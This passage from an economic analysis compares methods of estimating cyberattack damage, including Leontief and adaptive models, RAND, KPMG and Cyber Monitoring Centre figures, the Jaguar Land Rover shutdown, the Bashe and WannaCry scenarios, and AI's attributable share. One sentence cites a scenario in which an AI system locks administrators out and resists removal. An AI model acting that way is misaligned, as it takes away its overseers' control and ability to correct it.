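| As a £100m fall in sector 1's output, with sector 2 going short | 366.7 | 203 |
| Sector 2 uses stocks and sector 1 catches up later | 0 | 0 |

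The outage is the same in every row. For an essential input that makes up 1% of a product's cost, such as a particular chip, the multiple would be 100 instead of 3.3.

A supply-driven version of the model follows losses from suppliers to customers, but it assumes that all inputs are perfect substitutes. In the example, it would put sector 2's loss at only £19 million, because sector 2 could replace the missing materials with more labour. Oosterhaven rejects that assumption because it implies that new cars could be made without engines.

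The fixed recipes of the Leontief model have the opposite fault. The model assumes that customers cannot switch to a rival's product, although most of the boiler factory's customers did, so it leaves out the rivals' gains. It also has no stocks or overtime, so output lost in one month cannot be made up later in the year. It assumes that firms can always expand output without raising prices. Oosterhaven accepts this assumption at the bottom of a recession but expects it to produce overestimates at other times.

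### Models that let firms adapt

Stéphane Hallegatte published an adaptive regional input-output model (ARIO) in 2008 to estimate the cost of Hurricane Katrina. It keeps the table of inputs each sector needs per unit of output, but moves forward in short time steps. At each step, a sector produces what its customers order or what its remaining capacity and the supplies it receives allow, whichever is less. Customers who cannot get supplies can turn to producers outside the region, and producers can work above normal capacity for a while. A later version adds inventories.

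In the two-sector case, suppose sector 2 holds £80 million of sector 1's product, about 16 days' use. Sector 2 can then run normally through the month-long outage, and the economy's value added falls by only £70 million, all of it at sector 1. If sector 1 can then produce 5% more than normal, it makes up the £100 million of lost output in two months. The only lasting cost is the extra expense of overtime.

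Computable general equilibrium models also include prices. When cement is scarce, its price rises, so some builders switch materials, some postpone work and other producers make more. The size of these responses depends on elasticities, which measure how much people change what they buy or sell when a price changes. Oosterhaven considers such a model, with several regions and sectors, the ideal tool, but it is expensive to build. Responses are also much weaker in the first weeks than later, so using long-run elasticities for a one-week outage underestimates the loss. As a compromise, Oosterhaven searches for the set of transactions closest to the normal pattern that the remaining capacity allows. This method needs less data, but its only behavioural assumption is that firms and households keep to their habits as far as they can.

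Defenders of the inoperability model have also made some concessions. *Return of the inoperability* (2019) sets the model aside and proposes a new role for the concept of inoperability.

Estimates for the same incident can differ several-fold depending on the method. KPMG's *The economic impact of a systemic cyber incident to the rail network* (2025) cites a 2016 study by Kelly and others of a hypothetical 3-to-12-week British blackout caused by a cyberattack. Adding up losses by sector gives £11.6 billion to £85.5 billion. Comparing GDP over the next five years with its expected path gives £49 billion to £442 billion, four to five times as much. Some of that gap comes from the longer period rather than the model, but a newspaper could quote either range as the cost of the same blackout.

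For an outage of days or weeks, an adaptive model that includes stocks seems best, because stocks and overtime matter most over that period. A plain Leontief estimate is a useful first calculation, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound, as the table of treatments shows.

An adaptive model can also change the estimate of AI's share of the damage. Suppose a factory holds five days of parts and an attack stops its supplier for eight days, so the factory loses three days of output. If the same attackers would have caused a five-day outage without AI, the factory's whole loss is due to AI. A Leontief model, in which losses rise in proportion to the outage, would attribute only three-eighths of the loss to AI. Substitution also reduces losses less if AI lets attackers hit many suppliers at once, because the rivals who would have replaced the lost supply are down too.

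### RAND's global estimates

The largest published estimates that use input-output tables come from the research organisation RAND. In 2018 it released three models of the global cost of cyber risk. An accompanying spreadsheet, Dreyer (2018), *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk Calculator*, lets users change the assumptions. The models estimate the direct cost in each sector and country, then use OECD data for more than 60 countries to add knock-on costs between sectors.

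| Model | Direct cost | Total cost | Total ÷ direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $275 billion | $799 billion | 2.9 |
| 2 | $3.2 trillion | $10.1 trillion | 3.2 |
| 3 | $6.6 trillion | $22.5 trillion | 3.4 |

In *Estimating the Cost of Internet Insecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called RAND's study the best attempt he had seen, but noted that its results varied widely. The totals run from 1.1% to 32.4% of world GDP, and RAND describes them as highly sensitive to the inputs.

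Lukosiute and colleagues explain why none of these figures is a yearly loss. Models 1 and 2 multiply the value of a sector's assets and income by the share exposed to cyberattack, and then by the share of that exposed value an attack would destroy. Neither includes the probability of an attack. Model 1 takes its shares from a Deloitte analysis of about 50 Dutch companies. Model 2 uses the same estimates of the share destroyed but treats all assets and income as exposed, even a cornfield, as RAND acknowledges. That largely explains why its total is more than ten times Model 1's.

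Model 3 takes about 900 recorded incidents, calculates the share of revenue that each victim lost, and applies those shares to the output of whole sectors. This ignores how few firms have an incident in a given year. If 5% of firms have one and each loses 2% of its revenue, the sector loses 0.1%, but Model 3 would give 2%. Its records also over-represent severe cases. A rough correction for incident frequency is to multiply the model's direct cost of $6.6 trillion by the Cyentia Institute's two incident rates, 0.008 and 0.15 per firm per year, which would reduce it to about $53 billion or $990 billion.

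The estimates of knock-on costs are doubtful too. Suppliers' losses alone could produce totals of about three times the direct cost only if value added were a third of sales or less, so such totals may also include customers' losses or count gross output. Lukosiute and colleagues seem right that the models are useful for scenario planning and theoretical worst cases. The models' results are not a suitable baseline to multiply by AI's percentage uplift.

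### A week without train radio

KPMG estimated for the UK government what would happen if an attack disabled the radio system that British signallers and train drivers use. In the scenario, a few lines stop at once, trains elsewhere slow to 60 mph after four hours, and the disruption lasts a week. KPMG took the scale of the disruption from Storm Eunice in 2022, assuming that 53% of trains do not run and passengers make a third fewer journeys.

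The estimate of up to £1.8 billion has three parts. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, loses £123 million, passengers lose time worth £281 million, and the economy loses up to £1,397 million of value added. The total combines private loss, welfare loss and lost value added, so it is not a clean measure of any of the three.

Network Rail's £123 million includes £109.5 million in compensation to train and freight operators and a fine of about £2.9 million, both of which are transfers. KPMG enters the operators' own loss as zero because of the compensation. But the journeys were still lost, and by KPMG's own figures the operators' lost value added was £37.5 million for passengers and £5.7 million for freight. The table shows these parts separately.

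| £ million | KPMG's sum | Lost value added | Welfare loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compensation and fine | 112.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Network Rail's lost profit | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Network Rail's response and recovery | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Operators' lost value added | 0 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Passengers' time | 281.3 | 0 | 281.3 |
| Lost work days | 116.7 | 116.7 | 116.7 |
| Builders and makers of building materials | 520.1 | 0–520.1 | 0–520.1 |
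| Supply chains | 760.1 | 0–760.1 | 0–760.1 |
| Total | 1,801 | 169–1,450 | 452–1,732 |

Some of the smaller figures are probably too high. Most of the passengers' loss comes from counting a 90-minute wait for each of the roughly 16 million journeys on cancelled trains. But KPMG also assumes that about 10 million of the week's usual journeys do not take place by rail, and many of those people would have stayed at home, losing something but not necessarily 90 minutes. The 397,600 lost work days are about 4% of those 10 million journeys, so KPMG seems to have counted one work day per missing journey, although most commuters make two journeys a day.

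The two largest items depend on building materials. KPMG estimates that trains would fail to deliver £148 million of construction products and minerals. It assumes that output at builders and at makers of cement, concrete, glass and similar products falls in proportion, which gives £520 million of lost value added. This is the two-sector case in which sector 2 runs short, with no stocks, no lorries to replace the trains and no catching up. KPMG calls the £520 million an upper bound. Its lower bound is zero, which assumes that builders have enough materials on site or finish the work later, and that suppliers lose nothing permanently.

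KPMG then adds £760 million for supply chains by applying Leontief multipliers to the value added lost in construction and rail. This counts some of the lost output of cement and glass makers twice, once because their own materials did not arrive and again because builders ordered less from them. KPMG may also have counted the direct loss in construction and rail twice, which would be a larger overlap. It defines its multipliers as including that loss, and the £760 million is at least 1.35 times the value added it multiplied. If KPMG did not subtract the direct loss, the true addition for supply chains would be only about £200 million. If it did, the full multiplier is at least 2.35, which is possible only if value added is less than 43% of sales in those sectors.

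Checking the multiplier could therefore lower the total by more than £500 million. Finding out how many days' supply of cement and aggregate builders keep on site could lower it even more.

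## The Jaguar Land Rover shutdown of 2025 as a worked case

Unlike the cost of KPMG's hypothetical rail attack, the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) shutdown can be checked against accounts. On 2 September 2025, JLR, a British carmaker owned by India's Tata group, announced a cyber incident and said it had shut down its systems worldwide. Its factories stood still for about five weeks, restarted in stages from 8 October and were back to normal by mid-November. JLR has not disclosed how the attackers got in, and there is no basis for calling the attack AI-enabled, but an estimator would calculate its cost the same way if it were.

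### The Cyber Monitoring Centre

The best-known estimate of the damage is £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, from the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a non-profit that estimates what large cyber incidents cost the UK. Its technical committee has 30 days to assess each incident (Leiserson 2025, *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*). The CMC published its JLR figure on 22 October, only two weeks after the factories began restarting.

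The committee also places each incident on a five-point scale modelled on the one for hurricanes. Category 1 starts at £100 million and Category 5 covers anything above £5 billion, according to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*. JLR was in Category 3, which covers £1 billion to £5 billion. Earlier in 2025, the CMC had put the attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op together in Category 2, at £270–440 million. Besides cost, the scale measures the number of UK organisations affected, according to techUK's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched*, though Leiserson describes this second measure as the number of citizens.

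CIR Magazine's *CMC launches first ever cyber event severity scale* reports that the insurer CFC and the law firm Weightmans launched the CMC. CFC also provided its initial funding. The committee's members come from outside insurance, and its chair, Ciaran Martin, used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. But insurers still have an interest in the results. Leiserson points out that they could write the categories into policies, for example by refusing to cover Category 5 losses, so a high category could save them money. Large published losses also help them sell cover. These interests do not show that the £1.9 billion estimate is biased, but they are a good reason to rebuild it.

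### Rebuilding the £1.9 billion

The CMC worked from public financial data, sales volumes and information on suppliers, according to Plant Services' *Cyberattack monitoring group estimates Jaguar hack cost UK $2.5 billion* (2025). It did not have JLR's internal data. The main inputs and results of its estimate are below.

| Item | CMC's figure |
| --- | --- |
| Normal output lost at the UK plants | About 5,000 vehicles a week |
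| JLR's loss while they stood still | £108 million a week |
| Length of the full stoppage | About 5 weeks |
| Return to full production | Early January 2026 |
| JLR's share of the total, including recovery costs | More than half |
| Share of suppliers, dealers and others | The rest, across more than 5,000 organisations |
| Left out | Losses outside the UK, any ransom |

The assumed normal output of 5,000 vehicles a week from the UK looks reasonable. JLR's *Interim Report* implies that the company sold about 87,300 vehicles to dealers from April to June 2025, or 6,700 a week, from all its plants except a Chinese joint venture.

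The £108 million consists of fixed costs and missed profit, as NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025) explains, and comes to £21,600 per vehicle. Autocar's *Cyber attack could be costing JLR £5 million a day*, published during the shutdown, gives a much lower estimate. It quotes the economist David Bailey, who put lost profit at up to £5 million a day and lost revenue at £72 million. Over a five-day week, that is up to £25 million of profit, less than a quarter of the CMC's figure.

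The gap arises because Bailey's profit figure applies JLR's usual margin to the lost revenue, as if every cost had stopped when production did. But JLR's employee costs barely changed. They were £800 million in the quarter that included the September stoppage, compared with £811 million a year earlier. The CMC's approach therefore measures private loss better, though its estimate may be slightly too high because JLR used some of the idle time to develop and test electric models.

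Five weeks at £108 million a week is £540 million, or 28% of the £1.9 billion total, so most of the estimate depends on the restart and on other firms' losses. If output rose in a straight line from zero on 8 October to normal in early January, JLR would lose the equivalent of another 6.4 weeks, for a total of 11.4 weeks and £1.23 billion. But the CMC also expected overproduction afterwards. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *‘UK’s Most Damaging Cyber Event’* mentions industry discussions of running at 120% of previous capacity for three months, which would make up 2.6 weeks of output. That leaves 8.8 weeks and £950 million, half of the total. Adding recovery costs brings JLR's share to "more than half".

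The CMC may have used a different path, but this one fits what it published and suggests that the £1.9 billion already allows for some catching up. On this path, other organisations lost somewhat less than £950 million in total, or under £190,000 each on average. Losses varied widely around that average. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR Cyberattack* describes one supplier that dismissed 40 people, almost half its staff.

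### What JLR's accounts add

JLR's accounts record a charge for the cyber incident that is much smaller than the CMC's figure. The charge was £196 million for July to September and £64 million for October to December, £260 million in all. It covers only response costs, because JLR's accounting policy limits it to extra costs that result directly from the incident. It leaves out profit on cars that the factories did not build, so quoting it as the cost of the attack would miss most of the damage.

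JLR's quarterly results reflect the lost profit, along with everything else that affected the company that year. Three weeks before the attack, JLR (2025) reported that its profit for April to June had fallen by 49%, mainly because of new US tariffs and exchange rates. JLR (2025) then reported a loss for July to September, and JLR (2026) reported another for October to December. The results that JLR (2026) published in May showed a profit again.

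| Quarter | Profit a year earlier, £m | Profit, £m | Cyber costs recorded separately, £m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April–June 2025 | 693 | 351 | 0 |
| July–September 2025 | 398 | −485 | 196 |
| October–December 2025 | 523 | −310 | 64 |
| January–March 2026 | 875 | 458 | Not given |

Comparing the two middle quarters with the year before gives a fall of £1.72 billion, and adding the £260 million makes £1.98 billion. This total is close to the CMC's estimate only by coincidence. The CMC's figure covers the whole UK, with only about half of it at JLR, while the £1.98 billion covers JLR's worldwide business and includes the effect of the tariffs as well as the attack.

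A better baseline uses the quarters before and after the disruption. Profit was about half its year-earlier level both just before the attack and after production had recovered. If it had also halved in the disrupted quarters, JLR would have made about £460 million instead of losing £795 million. The difference is £1.26 billion, and adding response costs brings the total to about £1.5 billion.

This baseline has errors in both directions. Tariffs cost JLR £254 million from April to June but only £74 million in the next quarter, so profit might have fallen by less than half without the attack, in which case the true loss would be larger. But some of the profit in January to March probably came from cars that the shutdown had delayed, which would make the baseline too high.

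JLR's own forecasts provide a second baseline. In August it expected an operating margin of 5–7% for the year to March 2026, and the actual margin was 0.7%. If revenue without the attack had been 10% below the previous year's £29 billion, in line with the falls in the first and last quarters, a margin of 5–7% would have meant £1.3–1.8 billion of operating profit. JLR made £160 million. Adding response costs brings the estimated loss to £1.4–1.9 billion. But the August forecast may have been optimistic, since the margin in the quarter just reported was only 4.0%. If JLR had stayed at 4.0% all year, the loss would be £1.1 billion, including response costs.

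So, judging by the accounts, JLR alone lost between £1.1 billion and £1.9 billion, compared with perhaps £1 billion in the CMC's estimate. Part of the difference is that the accounts also cover plants JLR stopped abroad, including one in Slovakia. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the CMC set JLR's share too high, and it may be somewhat low.

### Cars that customers still got

Lost production is a poor guide to how many cars customers went without, because dealers could sell cars they had in stock. The shutdown reduced JLR's wholesales (its sales to dealers) more than retail sales (dealers' sales to customers). From October to December 2025, wholesales were 43.3% lower than a year earlier and retail sales were 25.1% lower (JLR, 2026).

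Retail sales were already falling. They were 15% lower than a year earlier in April to June, and JLR (2026) reported a 14.3% fall for January to March. If that trend had continued from July to December, customers would have bought about 13,500 more vehicles than they did. The same calculation for wholesales, which were down 10.7% before the attack, gives a shortfall of about 46,000. The difference of roughly 32,000 vehicles came mostly from dealers' stock and cars in transit.

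These figures are rough, partly because retail sales include the Chinese joint venture and wholesales do not. But the 46,000 equals nearly seven weeks of JLR's worldwide sales, close to the loss implied by the production record. Output was back to normal by mid-November, about seven weeks sooner than the CMC had assumed. If output rose in a straight line during the restart, JLR's UK plants lost the equivalent of 7.7 weeks of normal output.

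How much of that loss is permanent depends on whether dealers rebuild their stocks and whether waiting customers come back. JLR's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) says that lower dealer stocks and a larger order book allowed the company to recover some of the impact later, but does not give an amount. The next table shows how much this matters, starting from the reconstruction of the CMC's estimate and assuming that other firms' losses change in proportion to JLR's.

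| Path of output | Weeks of output lost for good | JLR's loss | UK total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal in early January, nothing made up | 11.4 | £1.23bn | £2.5bn |
| Normal in early January, then 120% for three months | 8.8 | £0.95bn | £1.9bn |
| Normal in mid-November, nothing made up | 7.7 | £0.83bn | £1.7bn |
| Normal in mid-November, then 120% for three months | 5.1 | £0.55bn | £1.1bn |

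Each week of lost output that JLR later makes up reduces the total by about £0.2 billion. The last figure is probably about £0.1 billion too low, because overtime at the factories does not reduce the consultants' bills. Even so, it is close to the £1 billion boundary between Category 2 and Category 3.

JLR showed little sign of catching up by March 2026. If it had sold a fifth more than its reduced normal level from January to March, revenue would have been about 8% above the year before, but it was 11.1% below. Weak demand may have hidden some recovery, since retail sales in China fell by 34.6% in that quarter. On this evidence, the third row seems the most likely of the four for output. JLR's accounts suggest a larger loss per week than £108 million, which would push the total back up. Any figure from about £1.5 billion to well over £2 billion is therefore defensible, including the CMC's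 £1.9 billion. Leiserson noted in November 2025 that the CMC would need to validate its first assessments the following year.

The 13,500 missing retail sales are a different kind of loss. Some of these customers may have kept their old car longer, and others presumably bought from a rival, though it is unclear how many. As with the boiler factory, sales that went to foreign rivals are a loss to the UK, and JLR sells much of its output abroad. The Record puts the company's production at roughly 4% of all British goods exports.

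### The loan guarantee and the national figures

The UK government guaranteed a £1.5 billion commercial loan to JLR. Adding the full amount to the damage estimate, for a total of £3.4 billion, would overstate the cost, because even a drawn loan has to be paid back. JLR had not drawn the loan by the end of March 2026, and the CMC had assumed that it would not. The cost to taxpayers is the expected loss from default, less any fee. If JLR had drawn the full loan, with a 2% chance of default and half the money recoverable, the expected loss would be £15 million before any fee. The same reasoning applies to the £500 million scheme through which JLR paid suppliers early.

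National statistics are only a rough check on any of these totals. UK GDP is about £250 billion a month. At £108 million a week, JLR's lost fixed costs and profit for September come to roughly £460 million, a little under 0.2% of monthly GDP. Adding a similar amount for suppliers and others would bring the share to nearly 0.4%. Car output would show the shutdown more clearly, but SupplyChainBrain reports that the industry was already heading for perhaps its lowest production in more than seven decades, partly because JLR had stopped making the old Jaguar models.

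### Whether the attackers used AI

A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility on Telegram for the attack and posted what it said were images of JLR's internal systems. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions reports that security researchers think the attackers exploited a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, business software that JLR used. JLR has not confirmed either point. It has also not said whether the attackers used ransomware or a wiper, which permanently destroys data and usually takes longer to recover from.

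The article's account of the attack does not mention AI. One of the groups behind the name, Scattered Spider, is known for phishing and for tricking staff into giving up passwords. AI can help with both, but that is not evidence that it did here. Nothing public shows whether the attackers could have caused the same stoppage without AI, so an estimator should record AI's share of the £1.9 billion as unknown, not zero.

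## Estimating damage from attacks that have not happened

The JLR estimates started from a real shutdown. Insurers also have to price attacks larger than any in their records, because one such attack could bring claims from thousands of clients at once. They use catastrophe models, which the industry first built for hurricanes and earthquakes.

### How a catastrophe model works

A catastrophe model has four parts. Exposure is what an event could damage, and hazard is how strong the event is and where it strikes. Vulnerability is how much each affected firm or building loses. The financial terms are the insurance policies' deductibles and limits.

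Suppose the exposure is 1,000 firms that each sell $100,000 of goods a day. The hazard is malware that infects 5% of them. Each infected firm loses 40% of its sales for ten days, or $400,000, so the total loss is 50 × $400,000 = $20 million. If half of the infected firms have policies with a $100,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit, insurers pay 25 × $250,000 = $6.25 million. A full model simulates thousands of events, each with its own yearly probability, and produces an expected yearly loss.

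Modellers have few past cyberattacks from which to set the 5%, the 40% or the ten days, so they often ask experts. For Munich Re's *Key insights into systemic cyber risk*, the reinsurer and the modelling firm CyberCube surveyed 93 cybersecurity experts. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that these experts would find a global infection rate of 10% surprising and 25% shocking. They also thought that good defences, such as prompt software updates and backups, cut a firm's chance of being hit by 50–80% and its cost if hit by the same proportion. Together these would reduce the firm's expected loss by 75–96%, so a model with the wrong share of well-defended firms can misestimate total damage several-fold.

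Experts' answers need checking too. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the survey found that a one-day outage of the major cloud providers would cost companies about 1% of their annual revenue. One day's sales are 0.27% of a year's, so the experts seem to expect a one-day outage to cost nearly four days of sales. That could happen if systems take days to recover, but the estimate would be far too high for a firm that makes up the lost sales the next day.

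### The Bashe scenarios

The best-documented cyber scenario is CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019), which the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled for a group that included Lloyd's, the London insurance market. In the scenario, ransomware spreads by email and encrypts 30 million devices within 24 hours (Lloyd's, *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*).

The exposure is every company with at least 20 employees in countries that together produce 92% of world GDP. The hazard is the share of companies infected, which the researchers set by size and sector using past malware outbreaks and expert opinion. This share is 1–9% in the mildest variant (S1), 2–16% in the middle one (S2) and 3–21% in the most severe (X1). Vulnerability depends on how far the malware spreads inside a company and how much the company's sector relies on computers. Outages last at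 most 30 days.

| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Lost revenue at infected companies | $50bn | $93bn | $112bn |
| Clean-up | $8bn | $15bn | $18bn |
| Ransoms | $1bn | $2bn | $2bn |
| Indirect losses through supply chains | $26bn | $49bn | $60bn |
| Total | $85bn | $159bn | $193bn |
| Total per infected company | $340,000 | $317,000 | $315,000 |

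The loss per infected company hardly changes, so almost all of the difference between $85 billion and $193 billion comes from the assumed infection rates. In X1 the malware also deletes victims' backups, but this does not visibly raise the loss per company, which is hard to believe because a firm without backups should take longer to recover. CyRiM does include extra claims for lost data in its estimate of what insurers would pay.

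The number of companies infected is still a poor guide to the loss, because in the model the largest companies have over 1,500 times the daily revenue of small ones. With equal outages, infecting 100 more of the largest companies would cost as much revenue as infecting 150,000 more small ones. This is one reason why the United States accounts for $46 billion of the $85 billion loss in S1.

Most of the total is lost revenue, which the researchers calculated by multiplying the daily revenue affected by the days of outage. They describe no deduction for delayed sales, rivals' gains or the cost of inputs. If value added were 40% of sales, as at the boiler factory, the $76 billion of direct and indirect lost revenue in S1 would be about $30 billion of lost value added. On the other hand, the model leaves out public bodies and companies with fewer than 20 staff, and WannaCry alone cost England's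 health service an estimated £92 million.

Halstead and Righetti could not find out what the assumed outages were based on or how the researchers calculated the indirect losses. They also doubt the assumption that infections inside a company rarely spread far beyond 40% of its computers, since NotPetya and WannaCry infected at least 90% of some victims' computers.

Insurers would pay $10 billion to $27 billion, based on policy limits that Insurance Journal (2019) gives as $500,000 to $200 million. CyRiM did not give a yearly probability for any of the variants.

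Later scenarios give both larger and smaller figures. In 2023 Lloyd's published one in which an attack on the global financial system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That is 18 times the loss in X1, partly because it covers a longer period. Batteries International reports that a 2026 model by the security company Centrii puts the damage from an attack on the batteries that support the Texas power grid at $12–65 billion. Centrii sells risk assessments to energy companies, which is a reason to treat its figure with caution.

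### WannaCry with more hours to spread

Another approach is to start from a real attack and ask how much worse it could have been. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours before a security researcher mostly stopped it. Halstead and Righetti think it cost $1–4 billion, and they start their extrapolation from $2 billion. They assume that infections would have kept doubling every 1.2 hours, that nobody had installed the available fix, and that each infection would have cost the same. After t more hours,

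damage = $2 billion × 2^(t ÷ 1.2)

| Extra hours | Infections | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 230,000 | $2bn |
| 2 | 737,000 | $6bn |
| 4 | 2 million | $21bn |
| 6 | 8 million | $66bn |
| 8 | 24 million | $210bn |
| 10 | 78 million | $674bn |
| 13 | 444 million | $3.9tn |

The last figure is almost 5% of world GDP in 2017. It is extremely sensitive to the doubling time. If infections had doubled every 1.5 hours, thirteen more hours would have caused about $0.8 trillion in damage.

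Infections cannot keep doubling, because the malware finds fewer and fewer computers that it has not already infected. If K is the number of vulnerable computers, the standard S-shaped curve is

infections = K ÷ (1 + (K ÷ 230,000 − 1) × 2^(−t ÷ 1.2))

With the 400 million vulnerable computers that Halstead and Righetti assume, this gives 205 million infections after thirteen hours and about $1.8 trillion in damage. This correction only halves the top figure, so larger reductions have to come from elsewhere.

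Halstead and Righetti give two other reasons for doubting the highest estimates in the table. First, defenders would have disconnected computers and installed the fix, which Halstead and Righetti think makes damage above $200 billion less plausible. Second, damage may not grow in proportion to infections. A company that has to close when 10% of its computers are infected loses little more when the other 90% are infected too, and the method for cleaning one million computers works for the next hundred million. The authors think this makes damage above $100 billion less plausible.

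The argument about closed companies is convincing for infections that spread within one company, but weaker for infections that spread to other companies. Society's loss per company could even rise as an outbreak grows, because fewer rivals remain open to take over the lost sales.

They also extrapolated from NotPetya in two ways. The first applies the Ukrainian finance minister's claim of a loss of 0.5% of GDP to the whole world, which gives $408 billion. The second applies an official's claim that NotPetya destroyed 5% of Ukraine's computers to the world's 2 billion computers, at $500 per replacement. The published result is $25 billion, but those inputs give $50 billion. The second method covers only the cost of new computers, not lost sales.

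Overall, they judge that worst-case versions of the 2017 attacks would have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. For an attack today they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion, because security has improved. The upper end comes from the Bashe scenarios, so those scenarios do not independently support it.

Scaling up in proportion can produce much larger errors. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) includes a scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out and resists removal. To estimate the damage, the study calculates what Hurricanes Sandy and Maria would have cost if each had hit the whole United States with full force. One result is $25.4 trillion, or 87% of a year's GDP. But hurricanes do most of their damage by destroying buildings and equipment, which the AI in this scenario leaves intact.

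### Working backwards from $100 billion

An estimator can also fix the sum and calculate how bad an attack would have to be to reach it. Matthew van der Merwe did this for electricity in GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, published in July 2026. He estimates that damage of $100 billion would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. This implies

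$100 billion ÷ (100 million people × 7 days) ≈ $143 per person per day

He describes such a blackout as about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. If disruption means the number of people without power multiplied by the number of days they lack it, the worst attack so far was equivalent to about 280,000 people losing power for six hours.

The $143 estimate can be checked against output and electricity use. US GDP was $29.18 trillion in 2024, or about $235 per person per day, so the estimate amounts to losing three-fifths of output for as long as the power is off. Americans use about 33 kilowatt-hours of electricity each per day, including business use, so the estimate works out to about $4.30 per lost kilowatt-hour, roughly 30 times the retail price.

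Published outage costs for businesses suggest that $143 may be too low. ORNL, a US government laboratory, estimated that an outage costs the average commercial or industrial customer more than $4,000 in every state, and up to about $12,800 in some. The country has roughly 20 million such customers, so a blackout affecting 100 million people would hit about 6 million of them. At those costs, businesses alone would lose $24–75 billion. Most American outages last hours, so a week-long blackout would probably cost them more. The loss to society would be smaller because some buyers would make their purchases later or elsewhere, but few competitors would be open in a region without power for a week.

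The cost per person is also higher in insurance industry scenarios. In 2015 Lloyd's published a scenario in which an attack leaves 93 million people in 15 states without power and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. That is at least $2,600 per person, compared with $1,000 in van der Merwe's estimate. The blackout may be longer in the Lloyd's scenario, or the estimate may include losses long after the power returns. Centrii's Texas scenario could affect 30 million people at a cost of $400 to $2,200 each, which is equivalent to three to fifteen days without power at $143 per person per day.

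So $143 seems the right order of magnitude, but it could be too low by a factor of two or three. If the true cost were $300, a blackout of just over three days would reach $100 billion. The cost per day is also unlikely to be constant, since the first hours mostly interrupt work, while food spoils and generators run out of fuel in later days.

The same formula is useful for checking smaller scenarios. In one scenario from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, about a million customers, or roughly 2 million people, lose power, and the attackers aim to cause billions of dollars in losses. At $143 per person per day, the outage would have to last about a week to cause $2 billion of damage.

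Fortune (2015) reports that Lloyd's gave its blackout scenario a benchmark probability of once in 200 years. Taken literally, that implies an expected loss of $1.2 billion to $5 billion a year.

### How large the largest attacks could be

Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and researcher at the University of Kent, thinks people greatly exaggerate the potential losses. His *Rewriting History* (2026) collects public estimates for 24 widespread cyber events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. The estimates total $350 billion to $380 billion, depending on whether one adds his figures for single events or for groups of events. The largest event, the SoBig worm of 2003, cost $73 billion, which is less than the mildest Bashe variant. Only $24 billion of the total comes from events since 2010.

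Johansmeyer argues that the losses have stayed small partly because damage from cyberattacks is often reversible, whereas a hurricane leaves tens of thousands of places that workers have to reach and repair. His paper *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* also suggests that the damage has a limit, since even the worst-case estimate of NotPetya's cost to Ukraine was 0.5% of GDP. He concludes elsewhere that the "big one" has probably already come and gone.

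He acknowledges that the data behind this record are poor. Many of the largest figures come from one consultancy, mi2g, which did not publish its methods and which critics accused of spreading fear. Halstead and Righetti found that estimates of SoBig's damage in a single congressional hearing ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. But if the old figures are too high, his case is stronger, because past losses were even smaller than he thinks.

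Halstead and Righetti reply that luck and the attackers' choices kept the 2017 losses down. A researcher happened to stop WannaCry within hours, the makers of NotPetya aimed it at Ukraine, and a fix had been available for one to two months before both attacks. Van der Merwe similarly argues that the states most able to cause a huge power blackout hold back because they fear retaliation. Johansmeyer sees a loss of 0.5% of GDP as a likely ceiling, but the same share of world GDP is the $408 billion in Halstead and Righetti's extrapolation, which is more than Johansmeyer's 24 events combined.

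His data can't settle the matter, because a record of 28 years is too short to show where the losses stop. Ten of the events cost more than $10 billion. If losses above that level follow the Pareto distribution, the best estimate of its exponent from n losses x is

α = n ÷ Σ ln(x ÷ $10 billion)

which gives α ≈ 1.03 here. About one in eleven events above $10 billion would then exceed $100 billion. Even with that tail, the chance that none of the ten would exceed $100 billion is about 38%, so the absence of such an event is weak evidence that one cannot happen.

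How often to expect a $100 billion event depends on the period used. Ten events above $10 billion in 28 years would imply a $100 billion event about once every 30 years. But nine of the ten happened before 2010, and the rate since then implies about one every 170 years. Johansmeyer's record is therefore a good reason not to treat losses of hundreds of billions of dollars as likely in any one year, but it does not set an upper limit on losses.

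His argument about reversibility is also weaker for attacks on physical equipment, because a utility cannot restore a destroyed transformer from a backup. GovAI analyses two routes to a $100 billion blackout, and one of them is damage to critical parts of the grid.

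## Estimating how much of the damage is due to AI

The methods described so far estimate the cost of an attack, regardless of AI's role in it. Estimating AI's contribution requires the attributable share, which is the fraction of the observed damage that would not have occurred without AI.

Suppose ransomware gangs attack 125 firms in a year, with a mean loss of £2.2 million. Without AI they would have attacked 100 firms, with a mean loss of £2.0 million. The damage is £275 million instead of £200 million, so £75 million is due to AI and the attributable share is 75 ÷ 275, or 27%. The share is still 27% even if the gangs used AI in 100 of the 125 attacks (80%), because most of those attacks would have happened anyway.

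A short formula links the two percentages. Let s be the share of all losses that comes from attacks in which the attackers used AI. Let U be the damage those attackers did, divided by the damage they would have done without AI. Then

attributable share = s × (1 − 1 ÷ U)

If the 25 attacks without AI cost £2.0 million each, they account for £50 million. The attacks with AI account for the other £225 million, or 82% of all losses. Without AI, the same gangs would have made 75 attacks and done £150 million of damage, so U is 1.5. The formula gives 82% × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.5), which is 27% again.

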